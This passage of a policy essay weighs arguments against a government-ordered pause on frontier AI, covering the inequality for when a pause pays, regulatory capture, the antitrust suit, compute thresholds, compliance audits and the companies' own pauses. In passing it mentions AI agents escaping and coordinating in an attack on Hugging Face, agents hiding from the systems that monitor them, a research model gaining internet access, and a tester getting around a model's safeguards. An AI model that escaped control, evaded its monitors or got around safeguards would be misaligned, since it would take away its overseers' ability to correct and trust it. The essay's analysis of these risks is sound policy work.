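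More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Thune told Axios "I do think that the threats are real", though he also complained of "fear mongering". Roll Call reported that Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, objected to calling the danger a "hoax" and said the industry needed something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to regulate itself. Under his proposal, Congress could then turn some of those rules into law. Josh Hawley promoted a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control.

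None of these three Republicans concluded that development should stop. Even a worse incident might not produce a pause, because an official can take the danger seriously and still prefer testing or self-regulation.

Speaker Johnson is usually quoted beside Trump, but he also belongs with those who think the danger is uncertain. He called warnings of extinction overstated and told Americans not to panic, though he also said the country needed guardrails "to ensure that AI doesn't run away", according to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026). He argued in the same article that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building frontier models and should leave safety to them. It is odd to trust these people with safety while rejecting their assessment of the danger. Johnson's partial answer was that the companies disagreed among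 themselves about what the guardrails should be.

### How much evidence a pause should need

Johnson's caution rests on the view that supporters of a pause bear the burden of proof. A pause would do large and fairly certain harm, including delayed medicines, lost investment and perhaps a lost lead over China, while the catastrophe it might prevent is a forecast. On this view, development should continue until supporters of a pause show that the catastrophe is likely. Thune's remark that some people always describe the worst case (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*) follows the same logic, as does Newsom's request for more empirical analysis when he vetoed a California safety bill in 2024.

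*Big bang, low bar*, an article on how to assess risk in public debate, rejects this standard. It responds to arguments for setting extinction aside, including a Washington Post article that called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk". Its title refers to the principle that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. For example, people insure their houses against fire without proof that there will be one.

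A simple inequality shows where the two sides part. Let q be the probability of catastrophe if development continues, e the share of that probability which a pause would remove, H the harm a catastrophe would do, and C the cost of the pause. The pause is worth its cost if

q × e × H > C

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as the pause. If the pause removes a tenth of the risk (e = 0.1), the pause is worthwhile when q is above 1%. If it removes only a hundredth (e = 0.01), q has to be above 10%.

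*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. That figure is above the lower threshold and below the higher one. Huang would reply that the 5% is a guess, and he would be right, because the survey collected opinions about a probability nobody can measure. But the dispute is only partly about how likely catastrophe is. A senator could accept the 5% and still reject an American pause, reasoning that China would carry on and the pause would do little to reduce the risk.

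The inequality also helps explain why many politicians who reject a pause accept guardrails. If a testing rule costs a hundredth as much as a pause and removes a tenth as much risk, the probability needed to justify it is ten times lower. A politician may therefore consider the probability high enough to justify outside testing but too low to justify a pause.

A familiar objection to this kind of reasoning is that a large enough possible harm can justify almost anything. Opponents of a pause can also name a huge and uncertain harm. Johnson calls losing to China "a threat to every single American", but the claim that an American pause would give China a lasting lead is also a forecast. Politicians who demand proof that AI could escape control rarely demand the same proof that a pause would lead to Chinese dominance, though a consistent sceptic would discount both claims.

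Supporters of a pause add that proof may come too late, because only an actual loss of control would settle whether people can lose control of AI. Waiting is reasonable only if clear evidence would arrive early enough for the government to act before the harm. The executive branch can move fast, as it did when it took two Anthropic models off the market in June. But withdrawing products would not have prevented the July attack, which came from experimental models still in testing. Congress, which would probably have to authorise a mandatory pause, has not even passed a general AI safety law.

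Short of a catastrophe, some observations could still move a fair-minded person:

- **Towards concern:** agents that escape again after companies have fixed the known weaknesses, agents that hide from the systems meant to monitor them, or measurements showing that AI is speeding up its own development faster than safety research can follow.
- **Towards scepticism:** more capable models that misbehave less, attempted escapes that monitors catch early, or specific warnings whose dates pass without the predicted event.

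Amodei's forecast of a swarm that could take over the internet can be checked between March and September 2027. If nothing close to that ability has appeared by then, his judgement should count for less, though that would not refute him entirely, because better safeguards might be the reason. The July attack supports his claim that agents can coordinate in ways that nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because an attack on one company is far short of control of the whole internet, and even further short of the end of humanity.

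### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms

Critics who argue that talk of future AI catastrophe distracts from present harms usually want more regulation. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" called for action to contain the actual risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords made a milder version of the point. The committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material, but it did not rule out catastrophe. The article itself criticizes wealthy countries for planning to reduce future suffering while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer ones.

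These critics may oppose a pause that aims only at future superintelligence, but they give little support to leaders who want no new rules. Trump grouped the two kinds of worry together when he alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against "AI and Data Centers", which would include people who object to data centers near their homes as well as those who fear extinction.

The argument also depends on a chain of cause and effect, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks into steps. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts hype and investment, and these draw attention from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and the fear followed. It also questions whether more investment must mean less attention to present harms, but accepts that executives who resist regulation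 while promoting self-regulation could have that effect.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the warnings distract ordinary people. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

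The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of *immediate* harms should have fallen. Here is how those ratings changed:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
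|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

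A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a change. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. The only clear change is a rise in concern. The best evidence for distraction is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, but its p-value is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the larger third study did not reproduce the drop. In every group, people still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

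These results make it hard to claim that reading about extinction stops people caring about bias or lost jobs, but they are weaker evidence about governments. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender but not random. Participants read a few headlines once, more than two years before the warnings of September 2026. More importantly, a survey respondent can raise every rating at once, while a committee can hold only so many hearings and a regulator has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, also concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

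To test the distraction argument, someone would have to track bills, hearings and enforcement before and after a wave of warnings. One anecdote against it comes from Congress in September 2026. Kight and colleagues report that debate in Washington had mostly been about data centers and electricity before Amodei's essay. Two days after the essay, the House still expected to vote that week on a bill to protect households from higher electricity costs, while its leaders had no plan to stay in session for AI safety.

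The two sets of concerns also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other threats to humanity worse. The agent incidents connect the two more directly, because a break-in by AI agents harms a company now and is also some of the best evidence available about loss of control. A law requiring developers to report such incidents would help the victims and give sceptics the evidence they ask for.

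## The argument that AI companies want rules for their own benefit

People who run AI companies issued many of the best-known warnings of September 2026, and several politicians responded by asking what those people stood to gain. The politicians suspected **regulatory capture**, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. A rule that costs every developer the same amount hurts a small company more than a large one. The leading AI companies could therefore benefit from costly rules that newer rivals cannot meet, and their request for a slowdown might be a business strategy.

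Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, cites airline regulation as a precedent in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years. Erickson discloses at the end that Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote nearly all of the column, which is a reason to check its facts, but the column states the argument clearly.

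### What Vance, Trump and Sacks said

On 14 September Vice President Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies "begging the government to regulate them". He said it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He did not say which companies he meant or what hidden purpose he suspected.

His suspicion made him wary of adopting the companies' rules, but he did not reject regulation. In the same exchange, he accepted that there are "obviously risks to AI" and said the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China. He said Congress and the White House would ideally agree on lasting rules.

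Garekar reported that Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to cast doubt on the executives, but his premise conflicts with Vance's suspicion that they want regulatory capture, which companies seek because they expect to profit from it. If strong rules would ruin Anthropic and OpenAI, their request for such rules is evidence that they believe their own warnings, since few executives would lie to get rules that would bankrupt their companies.

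David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar until March 2026 and still chairs his council of science advisers, made the most detailed accusation. He wrote that if the companies found their unreleased models frightening, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he objected to two things he said they wanted in return. One was a waiver of antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel". The other was a government approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets people sue over harm from a product.

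It is not clear that Amodei asked for protection from liability. His September essay does not mention product liability, according to Erickson. Still, if Congress created an approval process, companies would have an obvious interest in arguing that approval should protect them from lawsuits.

Sacks also saw a selfish motive for the companies to slow down. He wrote that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. But a company has reason to fear such liability only if its product might help cause such an attack, so this motive supports the warning. It also fits poorly with Sacks's remark, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that "this is becoming a panic".

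### The same suspicion, opposite conclusions

Sacks distrusts the companies' motives and concludes that government should stay out. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, shares much of that suspicion but wants stronger government. When Amodei said in December that he would campaign for AI guardrails, Massie replied that technology executives already write the laws that regulate them and fund politicians through political action committees. Newsweek reported that he did not think Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it" and that he called for a president and cabinet secretaries who would break the cycle.

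The two men disagree about whether officials can resist the companies, and knowing the companies' motives doesn't settle this. New rules only add to the harm if every regulator ends up serving the industry, but if some officials can hold out, the remedy is to appoint them and give them real powers.

Many Republicans in Congress distrusted the AI companies but trusted their technology, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, also distrusts the companies but wants more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and points out that Anthropic is winning that competition while preparing to sell shares to the public. He concludes in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that "we cannot rely on the AI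 industry to rein in" its own excesses.

The dispute over METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, follows the same pattern. Amodei named METR as an example of the outside evaluators he would let into Anthropic. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Gyges (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it grants. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf notes that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. These are good reasons not to let a company choose and dismiss its own inspectors. The government could appoint them instead, though that is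 further from what Sacks wants than Amodei's offer.

### Which rules would keep rivals out

Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that takes in $10 million. Erickson's claim that large companies absorb audits easily is therefore right if every developer has to pay for one. Other designs have different effects:

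| Rule | Who bears most of the burden | Likely effect on newer rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for all developers | Small companies, relative to revenue | Raises the cost of entry |
| Audits above a size threshold | The largest developers | None until a rival grows past the threshold |
| A government licence before release | Every applicant, through cost and delay | Officials can keep newcomers out altogether |
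| Product liability | Companies whose products cause harm | Small at first, though one big claim could end a startup |
| A speed limit on the most capable models | Companies at the frontier | Rivals can catch up until they reach the limit |

Erickson treats a size threshold as a barrier that Anthropic would clear and startups would not. But legislators usually set such thresholds to exempt small companies, as several states have done. A startup would face the audit only once it trained a very large model, when $5 million would be a small part of its costs.

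He considers Meta the most exposed rival. By his figures, Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic and OpenAI have never had a profitable year, so no audit fee will drive Meta out of the market. A licensing requirement might hurt it, because Meta releases models that anyone can download, and officials might refuse to approve a release that nobody can reverse. His fear of regulatory capture is therefore much more convincing about licensing than about audits.

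*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in his November essay. Three of them (risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators) mainly add costs, so their effect on competition depends on where Congress sets the threshold. The other two, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pacing the frontier, would restrict the leading companies most, so Anthropic would gain commercially only if the limit also held back the companies behind it. The companies' ranking would then stay roughly the same, and all of them could spend less on racing. This benefit is closer to that of a cartel, and a group of customers described it that way in court.

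### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow their AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

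The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They say it began with the July statement in which lab employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but courts generally require more than similar behavior to find an agreement. Four executives publicly praising the same idea is weak evidence of one, and six days after the essay it would have been hard to show that any product had suffered. Still, the legal worry has some basis. Amodei himself had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests he thought some of those conversations might otherwise be illegal. Critics see the request as an admission that he wants a cartel, but a company that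 wanted to talk to its rivals lawfully would also ask first. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin its safety work.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They also take the danger of AI seriously. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

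If the plaintiffs won, companies would find it riskier to coordinate a slowdown privately. Each could still slow down alone, as Sacks recommends, but it would risk losing customers to rivals that did not. A statute would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. The lawsuit could therefore strengthen the case for the federal rules that Sacks opposes. Senator Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, but he also backs federal testing of their models.

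### What the companies have asked for since 2023

Most of the leading companies have not consistently supported costly rules, as they should have if they wanted such rules to shut out rivals. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models and said he did not want to slow down small startups. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting some of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

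That bill is a useful test because it was aimed at the largest developers and largely spared startups. If OpenAI and Google had thought such rules would protect them, they would have had good reason to welcome it. They opposed it, which suggests they expected the rules to hurt them more than any protection would help.

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) says Anthropic and other safety advocates had focused on transparency laws, data about AI's effects on jobs, and export controls on chips. Amodei calls these measures inadequate but says they seemed to be all that was possible. Export controls serve Anthropic's commercial interests because they hold back Chinese competitors. Transparency laws give it less of an advantage, because publishing a safety plan costs little and does not stop anyone from building a rival model.

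By June 2026 executives had another reason to want rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that AI investors and executives had donated heavily to Trump, expecting him to leave the technology alone. Then his administration imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. Executives said this improvised oversight was worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and asked for a formal framework. They may simply have wanted to know in advance what the government would allow, which is self-interested but has little to do with shutting out startups.

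These positions fit Massie's complaint better than Sacks's. Companies that fight demanding bills, negotiate amendments and then support milder bills may end up with weak rules. Someone worried about that kind of capture should want legislators to be tougher on the companies. The donations also show that an industry can shape policy by preventing rules. Companies that oppose a slowdown have interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown.

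### What a selfish motive can prove

In December, after the companies renewed their appeals, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that they might just want to "cement their market position and block new competitors". Even if that were true, it would not show that AI is safe.

A little probability shows how far the suspicion can go. Say a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious, and that companies would ask for rules with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.3 if it is not. After hearing them ask, the senator should raise the estimate to

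(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

Now suppose the senator decides that the companies would be just as likely to ask for rules if there were no danger, because they want to block rivals. Both probabilities are then 0.9, so the companies' request gives the senator no reason to change the original estimate of 20%. The request would lower the estimate only if the senator believed that companies were *more* likely to ask for rules when there is no danger.

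The senator would then have to look at evidence that does not depend on the executives' word, such as the July attack on Hugging Face and the opinions of people with no AI model to sell. Some of those people want much stricter limits than the companies do. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Erickson would answer that Anthropic's investors fund much of the movement for AI safety. If so, outside experts are less independent than they look, and their agreement with the companies should count for less. But that funding is a poor explanation for Lifland's demand that Anthropic stop, a demand Amodei rejects.

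Companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their statements. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei announced in November, giving up time in a close race. But the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in the company.

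## The argument that a government pause is unworkable or unnecessary

A politician can believe the companies' warnings and still oppose a mandatory pause because they think the government could not carry one out or that companies can slow down without an order. The practical doubts are serious because the government would need legal power to order a pause, a definition of the training runs it covers, a way to catch cheating, and a rule for when the pause ends.

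### Who could order a pause

The US government came closest to switching off frontier AI on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

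Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to block chip sales to China, but had never sent one this broad. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

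The law may not allow this. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release. Commerce could reply that distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities from its answers. But the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, while its letter covered foreigners of every nationality. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

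On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued over the order. Commerce soon let some trusted partners regain access to Mythos (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*), and on 30 June it lifted the controls (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The June order shows that the executive branch can take a frontier product off the market in an afternoon. It is much weaker evidence that the government could impose a pause, because the order restricted access to two finished models and did not forbid Anthropic from training another. The worldwide withdrawal was a side effect, since a company that checked its users' citizenship could have kept serving Americans. Export law governs transfers to foreigners, so it is a poor tool for stopping an American company from training a model and keeping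 it in the United States.

Harvard Law Review considers the president's emergency economic powers an even weaker basis for the June order, partly because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials". Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed giving the Department of Homeland Security new power to order model shutdowns, Roll Call reported. Their proposal suggests that the government does not clearly have that power now.

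A new statute might still face a court challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. If they do, a law against publishing models would probably raise a more serious constitutional problem than a limit on training them.

Training a frontier model is in one respect easier to control than using one, because training takes thousands of chips, which sit in buildings that inspectors can visit. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. That is a good objection to controlling copies of a finished model, but a weaker one to controlling training.

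### Which training runs it would cover

Coverage is usually defined by a computing-power threshold of the kind the Future of Life Institute suggested in 2023. The threshold is a number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and American rules have often set it at 10^26 since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A company with 25,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform 10^19 operations a second in total and reach the threshold in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months.

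The attraction of a threshold is that a company can work out before it starts whether a run is covered, and inspectors can estimate the total from the number of chips and the time. But a threshold measures what goes into a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, which range from roughly a threefold to a fourfold gain in efficiency each year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a threshold T has to fall after t years to

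T / g^t

just to keep catching models of the same ability. With g = 3, a line drawn at 10^26 would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^25 within two years.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A pause that began in January 2026 with a threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore have let Anthropic train most of the models it released that year.

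A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the word "most" in this statement leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in models of that size, the threshold would still cover those models for now.

Congress could set a lower threshold, but many more companies could afford a run of 10^25 operations, which needs only 2,500 of the chips in the example above for the same four months.

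Some efficiency gains also come from work that a ban on large runs would not restrict. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the threshold, so the relative contributions of data and design may differ for frontier models. But if these estimates are even roughly right, companies could improve their data during a pause and end it with a much better method for training the next model.

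Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on a model's pretraining loss, which measures how well the model can compress text after the first stage of training. Because loss measures a result, a company could not get under the limit by training more efficiently. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees three drawbacks that a complete system would have to address. He also notes that loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay under a loss limit and still make its models more capable.

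### How to check compliance, and when to stop

During a pause, most data centers would stay busy because companies would still be serving customers with existing models. An inspector who measured only a building's electricity use could not tell whether the chips inside were running those models or training a new one.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a fuller check. Each company would log every job its chips run, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. In the paper's example, a slowdown would cut the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research from 66% to 20%.

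Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method is not robust enough against companies that want to cheat. A company could do the work on chips outside the audit or label capabilities research as safety research, which is hard to police because much research serves both purposes. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. That is tolerable for a slowdown that cuts capabilities work from two thirds of computing power to a fifth, but it is a bigger problem for a complete pause, which allows no capabilities work. Doing any of this in China would be even harder.

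Outside inspection of AI developers has already been tried in a limited form. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the details might speed up other developers, is plausible. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check the reasoning behind them. Government inspectors could see such material in confidence, as tax officials see private financial records, though the public would then have to trust the inspectors.

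Supporters of a pause also disagree about what should end it. The 2023 letter set a limit of six months, which is easy to apply but unrelated to whether the danger has passed. Sanders and Casar would keep the pause until a regulator is operating. Pachocki proposes that companies not cross each limit until they reach a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. That is a better test in principle, but somebody has to decide when a company has met it.

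Lifland wants to hold off dangerous AI until researchers know "with high confidence" how to build it safely, which he expects to take many years. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. A senator who votes to pause until AI is safe therefore has little idea how long the pause will last. Congress could set an expiry date and vote on whether to renew the pause, as it does with some surveillance powers. This wouldn't resolve the scientific question, but it would limit how long each vote binds the country.

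### Whether existing powers are enough

Trump gave a different reason why new restrictions were unnecessary. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote in September, according to Roll Call.

Criminal law and product liability mostly work after someone has been hurt. They can also deter a company beforehand, but only up to a point, because no company can pay damages greater than its worth. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Amodei rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety and asks for regulation "*in addition to*" it. Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough.

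The June order is the best evidence that Trump has real power over the companies. The government can also get results just by asking. That same month, OpenAI limited the launch of new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). But no public standard governs these powers. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing new models by October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

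The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of what happened in June, and neither supports the view that no new law is needed. The administration says a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyberweapon. It says officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after officials had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate. If the administration's account is right, self-policing failed at the company that talks most about safety.

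Anthropic says the tester found a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. If so, officials used a vague power to shut down one company's products over very little. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and procedure.

### What the companies have done by themselves

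Speaker Johnson would leave the matter to the companies. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said in September, according to Roll Call. Two companies have since given him some support.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and reported that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The episode answers one practical objection, since a frontier developer can evidently stop its most advanced work and resume it without collapsing. But OpenAI was responding to an incident, and it decided for itself when to resume. Eleven days is also too short to show whether a company would hold back while its rivals pulled ahead.

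Anthropic's delay is a better example of precaution because no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company put off pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

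The AI Futures Project's median estimate of the effect is only two to three days, or about one day gained for every two or three weeks of postponement. Anthropic postponed one large training run but continued its research, so the run can start in January with whatever the company has learned in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

The same group modeled waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones:

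| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants the longer one required by law. The estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, built by people who favour a pause, and they assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress. Still, they suggest that what a pause covers matters more than how long it lasts. A compulsory pause on large training runs alone might frustrate everyone and delay progress very little. One that also stopped research would delay it more, but would need the kind of auditing that Dean and Larsen describe. If six weeks without a large run delays progress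 by only a few days, opponents can't consistently argue that a short pause of that kind would both achieve little and give China much of a lead.

Neither company's pause bound anyone else, and AI development overall has been speeding up. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR's November assessment found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That increase shows how much a company would have to give up to slow down alone. It does not prove that Amodei was insincere in his September essay, since much of the increase must have come before he published it.

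Senator Tillis tries to address this problem with his industry-led plan. He wants the companies to write the rules together and work out what they need to impose "a consequence if people fall outside of those regulations". Companies have little power to punish a rival that ignores a voluntary rule, and agreeing to try could bring another antitrust suit. Congress would probably have to impose the consequence, as his plan allows.

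## Guardrails aimed at particular harms

Unlike Tillis, many politicians who reject a pause want legislators to write the rules themselves, but only for specific uses and harms, such as credit decisions or a chatbot's conversations with children. Companies could keep training new models.

### Precision regulation and SAFE Innovation

The idea is older than the 2023 letter. American Banker reported that IBM described what it calls **precision regulation** in a 2020 blog post. IBM's Christina Montgomery recommended it in May 2023 at the Senate hearing where Hawley asked about a six-month pause. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) asked Congress for "rules to govern the deployment of AI in specific use-cases" and opposed regulating the technology itself. She compared AI to a wrench. People use wrenches to build desks and aircraft, and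 the rules for each product depend on its purpose.

Under her plan, the government would define which uses are high-risk and apply the strictest rules to them. Few rules would apply to a chatbot that recommends restaurants, but a company using AI to help decide who gets a loan or a job would have to assess the system's effects and test it for bias. People would be entitled to know when they were dealing with AI, and developers would disclose technical information about their models and training data.

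Montgomery told the senators that a six-month pause was unnecessary because "these systems are within our control today". Much of her argument depends on that claim, which was easier to defend in 2023, when models could do much less by themselves. If AI does only what its users ask, regulating its uses makes sense, as it does with wrenches. But a rule about deployment would probably not have covered the models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

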